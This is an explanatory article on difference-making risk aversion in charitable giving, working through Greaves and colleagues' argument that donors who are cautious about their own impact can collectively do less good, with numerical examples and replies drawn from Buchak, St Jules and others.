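# Risk aversion about one's own impact, and how it can defeat a group of independent donors

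## Two ways to be cautious about doing good

Difference-making risk aversion is a kind of caution that some people show when they give money or time to do good. They prefer an option that will almost surely achieve something to a gamble that will probably achieve nothing, even if the gamble would do more good on average. Some philosophers think this caution is only superficially like the ordinary prudence of savers who spread their money over many companies. Savers are poorer if they lose their money, but when a donor's grant fails, the world may still be doing perfectly well without her help. The people she hoped to help care much more about whether they get help than about who provides it.

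Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) gave the problem its best-known treatment in *On the desire to make a difference*, later published in peer-reviewed form in *Philosophical Studies* (Greaves et al., 2024). They start from pure benevolence, which they define as preferring one option to another exactly when it is better for the world. People who want to be benevolent more often talk about making a difference. MacAskill himself, in a 2015 book, described effective altruism as the attempt to make the most difference one can. The two ideas usually lead to the same choices, but they can lead to different ones when a donor does not know what her money will achieve.

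### Expected value and the difference made

The expected value of an option is the average of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. A grant with a one in ten chance of saving 50 lives, and no effect otherwise, has an expected value of 5 lives. Someone who maximises expected value picks the option with the highest average, regardless of how widely its outcomes vary.

The difference a donor makes is how much better the outcome is if she acts than if she does nothing, with everyone else's choices held fixed. It does not depend on who physically does the helping. Greaves and colleagues imagine Jacinta and Abdullah passing a pond where a child is in danger of drowning. There is room for only one rescuer and Abdullah is better placed, but Jacinta jumps in before he can because she wants to be the rescuer. She has a large causal role but, measured by outcomes, does worse than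 if she had stood aside.

A bigger difference is not always a sign of a better world, either. In another example, Jon can join the rescue after a landslide. If the landslide is severe, his help saves 6 people and 14 still die; if it is mild, he saves 2 and 1 still dies. If Jon always preferred the situation in which he makes the larger difference, he would have to hope for the severe landslide. That hope is odd, but it makes no practical difference, since he cannot control how severe the landslide is and ought to help in either case.

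The definition needs a baseline, and "doing nothing" is an imprecise one. For a donor it usually means leaving the money in the bank or, in Greaves's example from a talk also called *On the desire to make a difference*, spending it on very expensive coffee. St Jules (2024), in *Better difference-making views*, objects that any such baseline privileges one option among many, much as people sometimes treat harm they cause as worse than harm they merely allow. Greaves and colleagues grant the baseline for the sake of argument. They also mention comparing the donor's options directly in pairs, which needs no baseline, but they report that a risk-averse donor who did this could end up preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

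### Risk aversion and the running example

A person is averse to risk in some quantity if she prefers a sure amount of it to a gamble with the same average. If the quantity is money, for example, she prefers a certain $100 to a coin toss that pays $50 or $150. More generally, she dislikes any change that spreads the possible outcomes further apart without changing their average. Economists call such a change a mean-preserving spread.

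The standard way to model this is with a concave utility function, a curve that rises ever more slowly, so that each further unit counts for less than the one before. The square root is the usual textbook case, and Greaves and colleagues use it for illustration too. The square root of 100 is 10. The square roots of 50 and 150 average about 9.66, so the sure $100 wins, and a person with this curve would accept about $93 in place of the coin toss. (The square root has no real value for negative numbers, so a donor whose grant might do harm needs a different curve. The examples here avoid that complication.)

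Concave utility is one of several models of caution. Buchak (2023), in *How should risk and ambiguity affect our charitable giving*, treats giving under uncertainty as a choice of the best gamble, and points to recent work that disputes whether the best gamble must have the highest expected utility. On some rival theories, a person can be cautious even if every unit of good counts equally for her, because she gives extra weight to the worse outcomes. The distinction below concerns what the donor is cautious about, and it does not depend on the model.

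In the example used below, a donor must choose between two grants. The safe grant produces 1 unit of good for certain. The long shot has a 1% chance of producing 200 units and otherwise produces nothing. A unit might be a life saved or a year of healthy life.

| | Safe grant | Long shot |
|---|---|---|
| Difference made | 1 for certain | 200 with a 1% chance, otherwise 0 |
| Expected value | 1 | 2 |
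| Expected utility (square root) | 1 | about 0.14 |

The long shot does twice as much good on average. But a donor who applies the square root to the difference she makes takes the safe grant. The square root of 200 is about 14.1, so she values a 1% chance of 200 units at 0.14, compared with 1 for the safe grant. She would trade the long shot for a guaranteed 0.02 units. The long shot's prize would have to rise from 200 units to 10,000 before she was indifferent between the two grants, and its expected value would then be a hundred times that of the safe grant.

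### One's own difference or the total

A donor could instead apply the same curve to how good the world is overall, regardless of who made it so. This is risk aversion about total value. Rethink Priorities' *Risk Aversion in Wild Animal Welfare* similarly distinguishes difference-making risk aversion from what it calls outcome risk aversion, a special concern to avoid the worst cases.

A donor with no aversion to risk will favor the same grant whether she measures total value or the difference she makes. Total value is the value the world would have had anyway plus the difference she makes, and the first part is the same whichever grant she picks. So the grant with the higher expected difference also has the higher expected total. A cautious donor who takes square roots can get different answers from the two measures, because the square root of a sum is not generally the sum of the square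 roots.

Suppose the world will hold 25 units of good apart from the donor's grant. The safe grant raises the total to 26, whose square root is about 5.099. The long shot has a 99% chance of leaving the total at 25 and a 1% chance of raising it to 225. The square roots are 5 and 15, and their weighted average is 5.100, so the long shot is now slightly better. If the background is 10,000 units instead, the long shot adds 1.99 times as much utility as the safe grant, almost exactly the 2-to-1 ratio of their expected values.

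This is because the curve bends most sharply near zero and is nearly straight over any short stretch far from zero. A donor who considers only the difference she makes starts from zero every time she gives, however good or bad the world already is. If she considers the total good in the world instead, her grant is a small step along a distant, nearly straight part of the curve, so caution has almost no effect.

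That holds when the grant's success is independent of how the rest of the world fares. If the two are linked, caution about the total can push strongly towards the long shot or away from it.

### Mustafa and Evie

Greaves and colleagues illustrate the distinction with two donors who have $1,000 each. Mustafa is choosing between the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes insecticide-treated bednets, and the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, which treats children for parasitic worms. The main argument for bednets is that they save small children's lives, and for deworming that it keeps children in school. Mustafa thinks both charities are highly cost-effective on average, with the malaria charity slightly ahead, but that each has a 50% chance of doing no net good in the long run. He splits his money between them because his doubts about saving lives have little to do with his doubts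 about schooling, so doing so cuts the chance that he achieves nothing from 50% to perhaps 25%.

Suppose $1,000 does 102 units of good if the malaria charity works and 100 if the deworming charity works, and half the money does half the good. Each charity has a 50% chance of working, independently of the other. Giving everything to the malaria charity has an expected value of 51 units, against 50.5 for an even split, so splitting gives up half a unit of expected good. If Mustafa is cautious about his own difference and values it by its square root, the split scores about 6.07 and the single gift about 5.05, so he should divide the money. If he instead applies the square root to the total, with 10,000 units in the background, the single gift scores 100.254 and the split 100.252. Caution about the world still gives him a slight reason to split, which would decide the matter if the charities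 were equally good, but the malaria charity's small advantage outweighs it.

(A foundation that could fill a charity's whole budget would have a separate reason to spread its money, since its last dollar there would do less good than its first. At $1,000 that hardly arises.)

Evie accepts that preventing human extinction would be so valuable that work on it has the highest expected value of anything she could fund. But the chance that her $1,000 makes the difference is tiny, perhaps one in a trillion trillion, so she will almost certainly achieve next to nothing. She prefers a global health charity, which will probably do a modest amount of good. In her talk, Greaves gives AI safety work as an example of the kind of grant Evie turns down.

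If Evie is cautious about her own difference, her choice makes sense for the same reason that the safe grant beats the long shot. Caution about the total may well favor the opposite choice. Suppose, in the running example, that the world will hold 200 units of good unless a catastrophe, which has a 1% chance of happening, leaves it with none. The long shot is a grant that would avert the catastrophe. The donor still chooses between a 1% chance of adding 200 units and the certainty of adding 1. But the long shot guarantees a total of 200 units, while the safe grant gives a 99% chance of 201 and a 1% chance of only 1. Anyone averse to risk in the total would take the long shot, which has the higher average and no spread. It works like insurance, which cautious people buy even though they probably won't need it.

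Evie's $1,000 reduces the risk only slightly, but the benefit comes in cases where the world would otherwise be among the worst, and a concave curve gives those cases the most weight. Greaves and colleagues argue that the usual objection to this kind of giving, that it is too risky because it will probably achieve nothing, works only if the risk in question is to the donor's own impact. They do not claim that caution about the total always favours work on extinction. A long future might turn out very badly, and someone who dreads that outcome could have a cautious reason to leave extinction risk alone.

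The same goes for a donor who says she ignores tiny probabilities. In Evie's case, the probability that her gift changes anything is tiny. The probability of extinction may be large, and if it is, a rule of ignoring small chances gives no reason to ignore it. Some donors may also dislike having to guess at the odds. Economists call this ambiguity aversion, and it is separate from a dislike of long odds.

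Greaves and colleagues offer only anecdotal evidence that many people reason like Mustafa and Evie, and they allow for other explanations. A donor might disbelieve the estimates that favour work to prevent extinction, or feel that compassion or justice gives them a stronger reason to help people who are sick now.

### When everyone chooses this way

So far each donor has acted alone. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) considered groups whose members all follow a theory that gives each of them a different aim. He called such a theory directly collectively self-defeating when it is certain that, if everyone follows it successfully, each person's own aim will be worse achieved than if nobody had. In one of his cases, which Hammerton (2020) retells in *Agent-relative consequentialism and collective self-defeat*, two parents can each save either their own child from a lesser harm or the other's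 child from a greater one. If both save their own child, both children end up worse off than if each parent had saved the other's.

A related objection applies to cautious donors, because "that I make a difference" is a different aim for each person who has it. Greaves and colleagues argue that such donors can bring about a result that is certainly worse for the world than another they could have reached together, even where it is not worse by each donor's own preferences. They call this collective defeat of goodness, to distinguish it from Parfit's self-defeat. They conclude that caution about one's own difference cannot be an expression of pure benevolence, but they do not call it wrong. Defenders of the caution answer that making a difference matters in its own right or helps give a life meaning. Donors could also keep the caution but apply it to the difference they make as a group.

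## The case that this caution works against the good

Greaves and colleagues use the example of two donors, Rio and Renzo, to show how cautious donors can together do less good than they could have guaranteed. Both want to save lives, and each can make one grant, either Safe or Risky. Safe certainly saves two lives but also does a small harm, as bad as the loss of x lives. Risky has an equal chance of saving four lives or none. The two risky grants always have opposite outcomes, so if both donors choose Risky, they are certain to save four lives between them. In a talk on this work, Greaves ties both risky grants to a single coin flip, with one succeeding on heads and the other on tails.

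If x is 0.5 and each life saved counts as one unit of good, Safe produces 1.5 units for certain, while Risky produces 2 on average. The total depends on what both donors choose. Where the table gives two figures, each has a 50% chance.

| Total good | Rio does nothing | Rio chooses Safe | Rio chooses Risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renzo does nothing | 0 | 1.5 | 0 or 4 |
| Renzo chooses Safe | 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 or 5.5 |
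| Renzo chooses Risky | 0 or 4 | 1.5 or 5.5 | 4 |

(The 2022 working paper prints the total for two safe grants as "44 − 2x", a slip for 4 − 2x.)

Suppose Rio is cautious about her own difference and values it by its square root. Safe does 1.5 units of good, which she values at about 1.22. Risky has an even chance of doing 4 units, which she values at 2, or nothing, so its average value to her is 1. She therefore chooses Safe. Renzo's choice doesn't affect hers, because the effects of the two grants add up and her grant makes the same difference whatever he does. Renzo has the same preferences and also chooses Safe, so together they do 3 units of good. If both had chosen Risky, they would have done 4 for certain, because exactly one of their grants would have succeeded.

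The result holds for any donor who is averse to risk in the difference she makes, not only for one who uses the square root. Such a donor will give up at least a little expected good for certainty, so she still prefers Safe when the harm x is small enough. With the square root, Risky is worth the same to each donor as one life saved for sure, so both choose Safe whenever x is below 1. If x is just under 1, they do little more than 2 units of good when they could have done 4. Greaves's talk gives a version without the harm. Safe saves two lives and Risky saves five or none, so two safe grants save four people and two risky ones save five.

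The worse result depends on each donor being cautious about their own difference. Suppose that Rio and Renzo instead took the square root of the total in the table. If Renzo chose Safe, Rio would compare a certain total of 3, with a square root of about 1.73, to an even chance of 1.5 or 5.5, whose square roots average about 1.78. She would choose Risky. If Renzo chose Risky, she would choose Risky again, because that would make the total 4 for certain, with a square root of 2. The same reasoning applies to Renzo, so both would choose Risky and reach the better result.

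### Worse for the world, but not for either donor

Parfit's two parents, who each save their own child, have reason, by their own standards, to regret doing so. Rio and Renzo differ because both would reject a binding contract that required them both to choose Risky. Rio would be giving up a sure 1.5 lives for an even chance of saving four or none, a trade she has already refused. If they signed anyway, whichever of them saved nobody would regret signing.

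So the two safe grants are a case of collective defeat of goodness, not of collective self-defeat. Greaves and colleagues note that donors who are cautious about the difference they themselves make can also fall into self-defeat in other cases, but their argument doesn't depend on this.

People caught in collective self-defeat would welcome a way to bind themselves, and a promise or contract can solve their problem if they trust it, but Rio and Renzo don't want such an agreement. The people whose lives are at stake would want them to sign a contract, since it would save more lives for certain. So would any onlooker who cared about those lives and not about who saved them.

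Rio could reply that she set out to make a difference, not to do what an onlooker would want, and that she succeeded. That is a fair answer unless she also thinks of her choice as benevolent.

### Bad results from good preferences

Even people who want only the best for the world can get in one another's way, so a bad joint result does not by itself show that anyone's preferences are at fault. Greaves and colleagues illustrate several ways this can happen with examples of pairs of friends trying to have lunch together.

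Douglas and Gustav want to meet and don't mind whether they eat curry or pizza, but they can't reach each other. Douglas goes for curry because he expects Gustav to, and Gustav goes for pizza because he expects Douglas to. They eat alone because each is wrong about what the other will do.

Malin and Jill both prefer curry to pizza, but above all they want to meet. Each expects the other to be at the pizza place, perhaps because their department's seminar always goes there, so they both go there. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which nobody would change her own choice given what the others do. Meeting for curry would also be an equilibrium, and a better one. A phone call would be enough to arrange it, without a contract, because once each expects the other to go for curry, neither has any reason to go elsewhere.

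Thomas and Lél also prefer curry, but they disagree about what will come of their complicated relationships with the owners of both restaurants. Thomas believes that great happiness will follow if he goes for pizza alone, and great suffering if Lél does. Lél believes the reverse. If Lél goes for curry, Thomas thinks he should go for pizza to bring about the happiness. If Lél goes for pizza, Thomas thinks he should go too, to prevent the suffering. Lél reasons the same way, so they both end up at the pizza place, although both would rather have met for curry. This happens even though they agree completely about what makes an outcome good and differ only about the facts. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person has a choice that looks better to them whatever the other does, but both would prefer the result if neither made it.

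In all of these cases, the preferences are benevolent and something else causes the bad outcome. None of those other causes applies to Rio and Renzo. Neither has a false belief about the other, since neither needs any belief about the other to choose. They aren't stuck in a bad convention that they could change by talking, and they agree about every probability. Greaves and colleagues conclude that only the two donors' preferences can be at fault.

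### A definition and a proof

Greaves and colleagues define a stricter notion, strong collective defeat of goodness, which relies on statewise dominance. One option statewise dominates another if it is at least as good however the uncertainty resolves, and better in at least one case that has some chance of happening. The two risky grants statewise dominate the two safe ones because they yield 4 rather than 3 whichever way the coin lands.

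A group's preferences exhibit strong collective defeat if, in some possible situation where all the members agree on the probabilities of whatever is uncertain about the world, every Nash equilibrium is statewise dominated by some other combination of choices open to them.

Each part of the definition sets aside one of the lunches. Douglas and Gustav's failure to meet is no equilibrium, since either would have gone elsewhere had he known where the other was. Malin and Jill's pizza is an equilibrium, but not every equilibrium in their case is a bad one. Thomas and Lél do not assign the same probabilities. For Rio and Renzo, by contrast, two safe grants are the only equilibrium, and two risky ones dominate it. (Read literally, the definition also covers any situation that has no equilibrium at all, because it is then trivially true of every equilibrium that something dominates it. The example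 does not exploit that loophole.)

In her talk three months before the date on the working paper, Greaves used a simpler definition, under which preferences lead to collective defeat if people who act on them produce a dominated result regardless of what they believe about one another's choices. Rio's and Renzo's preferences meet this definition too, because each prefers Safe whatever the other does.

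The stricter definition is useful because some groups provably never meet it. Suppose that several donors value outcomes on the same scale, agree on the probabilities, and each prefer whatever has the highest expected value. They then agree on the expected value of every combination of choices they could make, and at least one combination has the highest. If a donor who was sure the others would play their parts in that combination could do better by switching, the resulting combination would have an even higher expected value, which is impossible. No donor therefore has a reason to switch, so the combination is a Nash equilibrium. Nothing statewise dominates it either, because a combination that was never worse and sometimes better would have a higher expected value. These donors therefore always have at least one equilibrium that nothing dominates.

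The proof also holds for risk-averse donors if they all apply the same concave curve to the total, since they still agree on how to score every combination. It fails at the first step for Rio and Renzo. If she saves four lives and he saves none, she scores the outcome at 2 and he scores it at 0. They share a standard of good and their curves have the same shape, but each applies the curve to their own impact rather than to the total, so they have no common score to maximise.

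The proof also doesn't guarantee that such donors will find the good equilibrium. The philosopher Larry Temkin has argued that there can be "Each-We Dilemmas", in which each of us individually does the most good we can, but together we produce a worse outcome. Clark and Pummer, in *Each-We Dilemmas and Effective Altruism*, answer that his argument is more controversial than it first appears. Among people who share their values and beliefs and simply maximise expected good, the proof limits how bad such a dilemma could be. They might get stuck, as Malin and Jill do, but there is always an undominated combination that each would be content to stay in if the others were there. Rio and Renzo have no such combination, because from two risky grants each would rather switch to Safe.

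### The argument, and two people who put pressure on it

Greaves and colleagues can now state their argument in two premises:

1. Truly benevolent preferences cannot exhibit strong collective defeat of goodness.
2. Difference-making risk-averse preferences do exhibit it.

It follows that such preferences are not truly benevolent. The example of Rio and Renzo establishes the second premise, which requires only one possible situation, however contrived. The example does not establish how often donors' risks are actually opposed, though many independent risks can have a similar effect.

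The first premise is harder to defend. Greaves and colleagues raise the worry that they have rigged the definition by excluding the known ways in which benevolent people go wrong together, then claiming that benevolent people never go wrong in the way that remains. They answer that the exclusions share a reason. Mistaken beliefs, bad conventions and disagreements about the facts can spoil the results of any preferences, so a test of preferences should hold them fixed.

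That answer would be complete if no other kind of benevolent person failed the test, but Hong and Liu do. Both care only about how many lives are saved in total, and neither minds who saves them. They differ in how they feel about risk: Hong is averse to risk in the total, and Liu is neutral. Someone will toss a fair coin, and the number of lives saved depends on the toss and on whether each of them chooses A or B. Greaves and colleagues give the example with two small unspecified quantities. With both set to 1, it looks like this:

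| Lives saved | Liu chooses A | Liu chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Hong chooses A | 50 if heads, 150 if tails | 1 if heads, 201 if tails |
| Hong chooses B | 98 | 49 if heads, 149 if tails |

Liu compares the averages and chooses B whatever Hong does. If Hong chooses A, Liu can get an average of 100 with A or 101 with B. If Hong chooses B, the averages are 98 with A and 99 with B.

Hong values each outcome at the square root of the total. If Liu chooses A, Hong's B gives a certain 98, while Hong's A gives an even chance of 50 or 150. Hong values that gamble the same as a certain total of about 93, so Hong chooses B. If Liu chooses B, Hong's A gives an even chance of 1 or 201, and Hong's B an even chance of 49 or 149. Hong chooses B again because its outcomes are much less spread out and their average is only 2 lower.

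So both choose B, and together they save 49 or 149 lives. If both had chosen A, they would have saved 50 or 150, one more however the coin landed. They agree on the coin's odds, and both choosing B is the only equilibrium. This meets the definition of strong collective defeat of goodness, even though neither of them cares about the difference they make individually.

Greaves and colleagues see two ways to keep their conclusion. One is to keep the first premise and deny that Hong and Liu can both be truly benevolent, perhaps because benevolence requires one particular attitude to risk, such as neutrality. That requirement seems less arbitrary if a benevolent person is someone whose preferences follow what is better, and if there is a single truth about which of two gambles with people's lives is better. Hong and Liu rank the gambles differently, so at least one of them would have to be wrong.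 But this reply sounds harsh, since both of them want the same people to live, and it means rejecting the common view that benevolent donors can reasonably differ in how cautious they are.

The other way is to amend the definition so that it sets this case aside too. Hong and Liu get into trouble because they differ in caution, much as Thomas and Lél do because they differ in beliefs. If Hong became as relaxed as Liu, or Liu as cautious as Hong, the proof would apply to them and the problem would go away. Rio and Renzo are already equally cautious, so they could avoid the problem only by caring about something else, such as the total or the difference they make as a pair.

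The amendment seems the better of the two replies. It adds another exclusion to a definition that already looked tailored, but it also suggests a simpler test that makes sense of all the exclusions. The test is whether a group of people with the same beliefs and exactly the same kind and degree of concern can still be certain to do worse than they might have. This can happen to people who are equally cautious about the difference they each make, but not to people who are equally cautious about the total and choose by expected utility.

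Greaves and colleagues do not claim that either version of the argument is conclusive. Someone could hold that benevolence is compatible with being open to collective defeat, even where the defeat would be easy to avoid. They find this view unattractive because, they argue, benevolence is a virtue on the grounds that people who have it tend to do good under normal conditions. They see no reason to apply this test only to one person at a time, so if a trait makes things worse when many people have it, that counts against calling it benevolence.

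The phrase "under normal conditions" gives defenders of this caution a reply. Two grants with perfectly opposite luck are not a normal condition, and a trait could serve the world well in ordinary life yet fail in a contrived case. To answer them, a critic would have to show that something close to Rio and Renzo's predicament is common among real donors.

Greaves also points out in her talk that neither Rio nor Renzo could have brought about the better outcome in which both chose differently. Hayward (2023), in *Doing Our Best*, calls the wish to be the one who makes the world better "a terribly self-important attitude", but he points out that an option can only be the best out of some set of options. Rio chooses only one of the two grants, so "both choose Risky" is not in her set. She is still open to some criticism, because Risky on its own does more good on average than Safe, whatever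 Renzo does. But she can fairly say that she gave up some expected good to reduce risk, as cautious people do, and that only the two choices together were certain to make things worse.

### One donor and a coin

To meet that doubt, Greaves and colleagues offer a companion argument with only one person in it. They call the example "Swap and sweeten". A donor has to choose between several options before someone tosses a fair coin. If she does nothing, the world will contain 10 units of good if the coin lands heads and none if it lands tails. An option that can be called Level adds 10 units either way, so the total is 20 or 10. Now swap the two results, so that heads gives 10 and tails gives 20, and call that option Swapped. Finally, sweeten it by adding x units if the coin lands tails. With x at 5, the options look like this:

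| | Total if heads | Total if tails | Difference if heads | Difference if tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Level | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Swapped | 10 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Sweetened | 10 | 25 | 0 | 25 |

For the world, Level and Swapped are equally good gambles. Each offers a 50% chance of 10 and a 50% chance of 20, and it can hardly matter which side of the coin gives which outcome. Sweetened is better than Swapped, since it gives the same result if the coin lands heads and a better one if it lands tails. So Sweetened should be better than Level too.

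The general principle is stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching each level of good, and a higher chance of reaching at least one. Sweetened dominates Level because both are certain to reach 10 and have an even chance of reaching 20, but only Sweetened can reach 25.

A donor who is cautious about her own difference may still choose Level, because it lets her add 10 units for certain, while Sweetened leaves her with an even chance of adding nothing. If she scores each outcome by the square root of what she adds, Level scores about 3.16 and Sweetened averages 2.5. Sweetened puts her off because it does all its good when the world would otherwise be at its worst and none when the world would have been fairly well off anyway. Nothing in the total explains her choice. Rio is in a similar position if Renzo has already chosen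 Risky. Her own risky grant then succeeds exactly when his fails, so it looks like a gamble to her even though it would make the total certain.

The sweetener, x, can be large before the square-root donor switches to Sweetened. Level scores the square root of 10. Sweetened scores half the square root of 20 + x, which is higher only if x is more than 20. With x at 19, she chooses an even chance of 10 or 20 units for the world over an even chance of 10 or 39.

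A footnote in the 2022 working paper gives the threshold as 2.5, which doesn't fit the example printed there but does fit the version in Greaves's talk, where the sweetener applies to heads as well as tails. In that version, the donor's difference is x or 20 + x, and the average of the two square roots equals the square root of 10 when x is 2.5. The footnote's figure is probably left over from that version. The argument needs only some positive x at which the donor prefers Level, so the slip doesn't affect it, but the correct threshold of 20 shows that the world can lose much more than the footnote implies.

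Greaves and colleagues need stochastic dominance because a donor acting alone never violates statewise dominance. If one option is at least as good as another however the coin lands, it also makes at least as big a difference however the coin lands, so a cautious donor won't choose the worse of the two. Sweetened does not statewise dominate Level, because Level gives the higher total if the coin lands heads. The donor also respects stochastic dominance when it is applied to the difference she makes. If one option gives her a better chance of making a difference of at least any given size, she takes it. She violates stochastic dominance only when it is applied to how good the world is overall.

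They also suggest comparing difference-making with how people think about their own lives. Suppose the donor is choosing a treatment for herself, and the units are the years she has left to live. Without treatment she will live for ten more years or die at once, depending on which form of a disease she has. The Level treatment gives her an even chance of 20 years or 10, and the Sweetened one gives her an even chance of 25 years or 10. It would be bizarre to choose the Level treatment so that she could be sure it had made a difference. She wants more years of life, and people who need a donor's help presumably want the same.

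This companion argument's second premise is that a purely benevolent person would never prefer a stochastically dominated option. Greaves says in her talk that she can only "thump the table and insist" on this, though she thinks it harder to dispute than the matching premise about groups. It does seem harder to dispute, because the donor could have had Sweetened just by choosing it, so nobody can excuse her by saying that the better result was out of her hands. A defender would have to say that it matters to benevolence how each possible outcome compares with what would have happened without her. But that is a concern with her part in the outcome, in addition to how good the outcome is. The defender may well be able to justify such a concern, for instance by what it adds to the meaning of the donor's life, but not as a pure wish for the world to be better.

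St Jules, who is quite sympathetic to this kind of caution, adds two objections that also apply when there is only one cautious donor. The first is that doing nothing is the only risk-free option by this measure, because it always makes a difference of exactly zero. The second is that a cautious enough donor may end up doing nothing, because almost anything else they could do might backfire or have unpredictable side effects.

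The other objection is that this caution can stop you from persuading someone to make a better grant. Suppose a friend is about to make a grant that will save four lives or none, with equal chances, and you could persuade him to switch to one that is certain to do as much good as saving 2.5 lives. The new grant is safer and does more good on average. But the difference you make by persuading him is the gap between the two grants, which is a gain of 2.5 if his original grant would have failed and a loss of 1.5 if it would have succeeded. If you are cautious enough about the difference you make, you will say nothing, even if he is just as cautious about his own and would have thanked you for the advice.

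### When the odds themselves are unclear

People can also apply attitudes other than risk aversion to the difference they make. Citing Petra Kosonen's 2022 doctoral thesis, Greaves and colleagues note that donors who ignore tiny chances of making a difference run into very similar problems. They work out the case of ambiguity aversion themselves.

The classic example has two urns. One holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. The other holds 100 balls, each red or black, in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the urn whose mix they know, whichever colour they have to bet on. Suppose two donors, Bussaba and Rochana, must each choose an urn. Someone will draw one ball from each. Bussaba wins if the ball from her urn is black, and Rochana wins if the ball from hers is red. A win on the known urn saves 10 lives, and a win on the unknown urn does as much good as saving 10.5.

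If both donors bet on the same urn, they bet on opposite colours of the same ball, so one of them is sure to win. Together they do 10.5 units of good if they choose the unknown urn and 10 if they choose the known one. But a donor who dislikes ambiguity about the difference she herself makes may well choose the known urn. Suppose each donor thinks her chance of winning on the unknown urn could be anything from 40% to 60%. The expected value of that bet is then between 4.2 and 6.3, against 5 for the known urn. In one standard model, a bet's score is a weighted average of its lowest and highest possible expected values, and the more a person dislikes ambiguity, the more weight she puts on the lowest. A donor who gives the lowest more than about 62% of the weight prefers the known urn. If both donors choose it, they are certain to do less good than they could have, which Greaves and colleagues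 count as strong collective defeat of goodness.

As with risk aversion, the problem with ambiguity aversion arises when donors apply it to the difference they themselves make. If Rochana has bet on the unknown urn, Bussaba can remove all the ambiguity from the total by joining her. A donor who disliked ambiguity about how many people would be saved would tend to join her.

The two kinds of aversion to ambiguity can also lead a single donor to different choices. Greaves and colleagues describe Catalina, who wants to influence whichever party wins an unpredictable election. She has to build relationships beforehand, and the stronger her relationship with the winners, the more good she can do for the country. If she wants to be sure of her own influence, she will court both parties. If she instead dislikes ambiguity about how the country will fare, she has reason to court only the party that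 would otherwise govern worse, so that her help comes when the country most needs it.

In her talk, Greaves applies the same distinction to donors who avoid AI safety because nobody can run a randomised trial of preventing extinction, and any estimate of what a grant achieves feels made up. That is a reason to think the difference the donor makes is ambiguous. But humanity's chances of survival were already extremely ambiguous, and she sees no particular reason to think that a grant to improve them makes them more ambiguous.

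"Swap and sweeten" has no counterpart for aversion to ambiguity. Under reasonable extensions of stochastic dominance to unclear odds, a donor can dislike ambiguity about the difference she makes and still always prefer the dominant option. Greaves suggests that this kind of caution may therefore be easier to defend than a dislike of risk, at least to anyone persuaded by the argument about one donor but not the argument about two.

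## The case for caring about one's own difference

A donor can defend her caution while admitting that it is not purely benevolent. She might argue that it works well enough as a rule of thumb, or that making a difference has value beyond the good it does.

### A rule for donors who know little about the world

Someone who pays for bednets can roughly estimate how many lives her money will save, but she has no idea how much good the world will contain afterwards. She may therefore judge grants by what they add, choosing those that will probably do some good and avoiding those that might do harm. People sometimes defend looking after one's own family on similar grounds. Parents know what their own children need and are well placed to provide it, so children may do better if each parent concentrates on their own than if everyone tries to care for all children equally.

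Such rules can go wrong. Rich parents who follow this one spend money on children who already have enough, and when Parfit's two parents follow it, both children come to more harm.

The defence also doesn't justify being cautious about the difference one makes. Not knowing the state of the world is a good reason to focus on that difference, but the donor could do so by choosing the grant with the highest expected difference. That takes no knowledge of the rest of the world either, and since the same grant also has the highest expected total, no other option can stochastically dominate it.

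A defender who wants to keep the caution can at least add a check against the worst mistakes. Suppose that a grant's success is independent of how the rest of the world fares, and that there is some lowest level to which the world could sink. In the running example, the safe grant is then certain to leave the world at least 1 unit above that level, while the long shot might leave it at the bottom. So the long shot cannot stochastically dominate the safe grant. (If there is no lowest level and the world's prospects are uncertain enough, the grant with the higher expected value can dominate after all.)

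"Swap and sweeten" fails this check because the same coin determines both how well the world does and whether the grant pays off. It also works only within a narrow range. With a sweetener of 5 units, Sweetened dominates Level only if the world would otherwise be between 10 and 15 units better on heads than on tails.

Work to prevent extinction fails the check too, since it does good exactly when the world would otherwise be at its worst. But a donor who prefers bednets may still be choosing an undominated option. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe that would leave the world with no units of good, and that the world will otherwise hold 200. The safe grant adds 1 unit whatever happens. The long shot cuts the chance of catastrophe to 9%, so it has a 1% chance of adding 200 units.

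| Chance that the total reaches at least | Safe grant | Long shot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 100% | 91% |
| 200 units | 90% | 91% |
| 201 units | 90% | 0% |

The long shot gives a better chance of securing 200 units but a worse chance of securing 1 or 201, so neither grant dominates. Avoiding dominance is a low bar, though, and the long shot still has the higher expected total, at 182 units against 181.

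To run the check, a donor has to know how her grant's luck is related to the state of the world, but the defence rests on the assumption that she doesn't know this kind of thing. The check also doesn't protect groups. Whichever grant Renzo chooses, one of Rio's options gives a certain total and the other might turn out better or worse than that, so neither dominates. Both donors could pass the check and still do less good than they could have guaranteed. The rule is probably only occasionally useful as a way of doing the most good.

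### Caution about the world instead

Lara Buchak's theory of risk gives cautious donors better support, but mostly for caution about how good the world is. As Mogensen (2022) explains in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, a person in Buchak's theory scores a gamble by starting from its worst outcome and adding each possible improvement on it, weighted by a function of the chance of doing at least that well. A cautious person's function shrinks small chances proportionally more than large ones. For example, it might square them, so that a 50% chance counts as 25% and a 1% chance as 0.01%.

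By this measure the long shot in the running example is worth 0.02 units, as it was with the square root, and the safe grant is worth 1. The two models give different results once the rest of the world is included. With the square root, a large amount of background good made caution about the total almost disappear. In Buchak's theory, a known background adds the same amount to both scores. With 10,000 units in the background, the safe grant scores 10,001 and the long shot 10,000.02, so a donor who cares only about the total should still choose the safe grant.

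This also helps Mustafa. If he squares the chances, splitting his $1,000 between the two charities scores 31.5 and giving it all to the malaria charity scores 25.5, and a known background doesn't change that gap. He can defend the split without caring who does the good. In *How should risk and ambiguity affect our charitable giving*, Buchak concludes that a dislike of either risk or ambiguity can give a donor good reason to divide her money.

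But the background is rarely known, and a cautious person most wants to improve the cases where the world does badly. Suppose things will probably go on as usual, which counts as 0, but there is a 1% chance of a disaster worth −100 and a 1% chance of a triumph worth 100. A donor can fund a steady programme that adds just over 1 unit if things go on as usual, insurance that averts the disaster, or a kind of lottery ticket that raises the chance of the triumph to 2%. Each adds 1 unit of expected good. If she squares the chances, the three options score as follows.

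| | Score added, if she is cautious about the total | Score, if she is cautious about her own difference |
|---|---|---|
| Steady programme | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Insurance | 1.99 | 0.01 |
| Lottery ticket | 0.03 | 0.01 |

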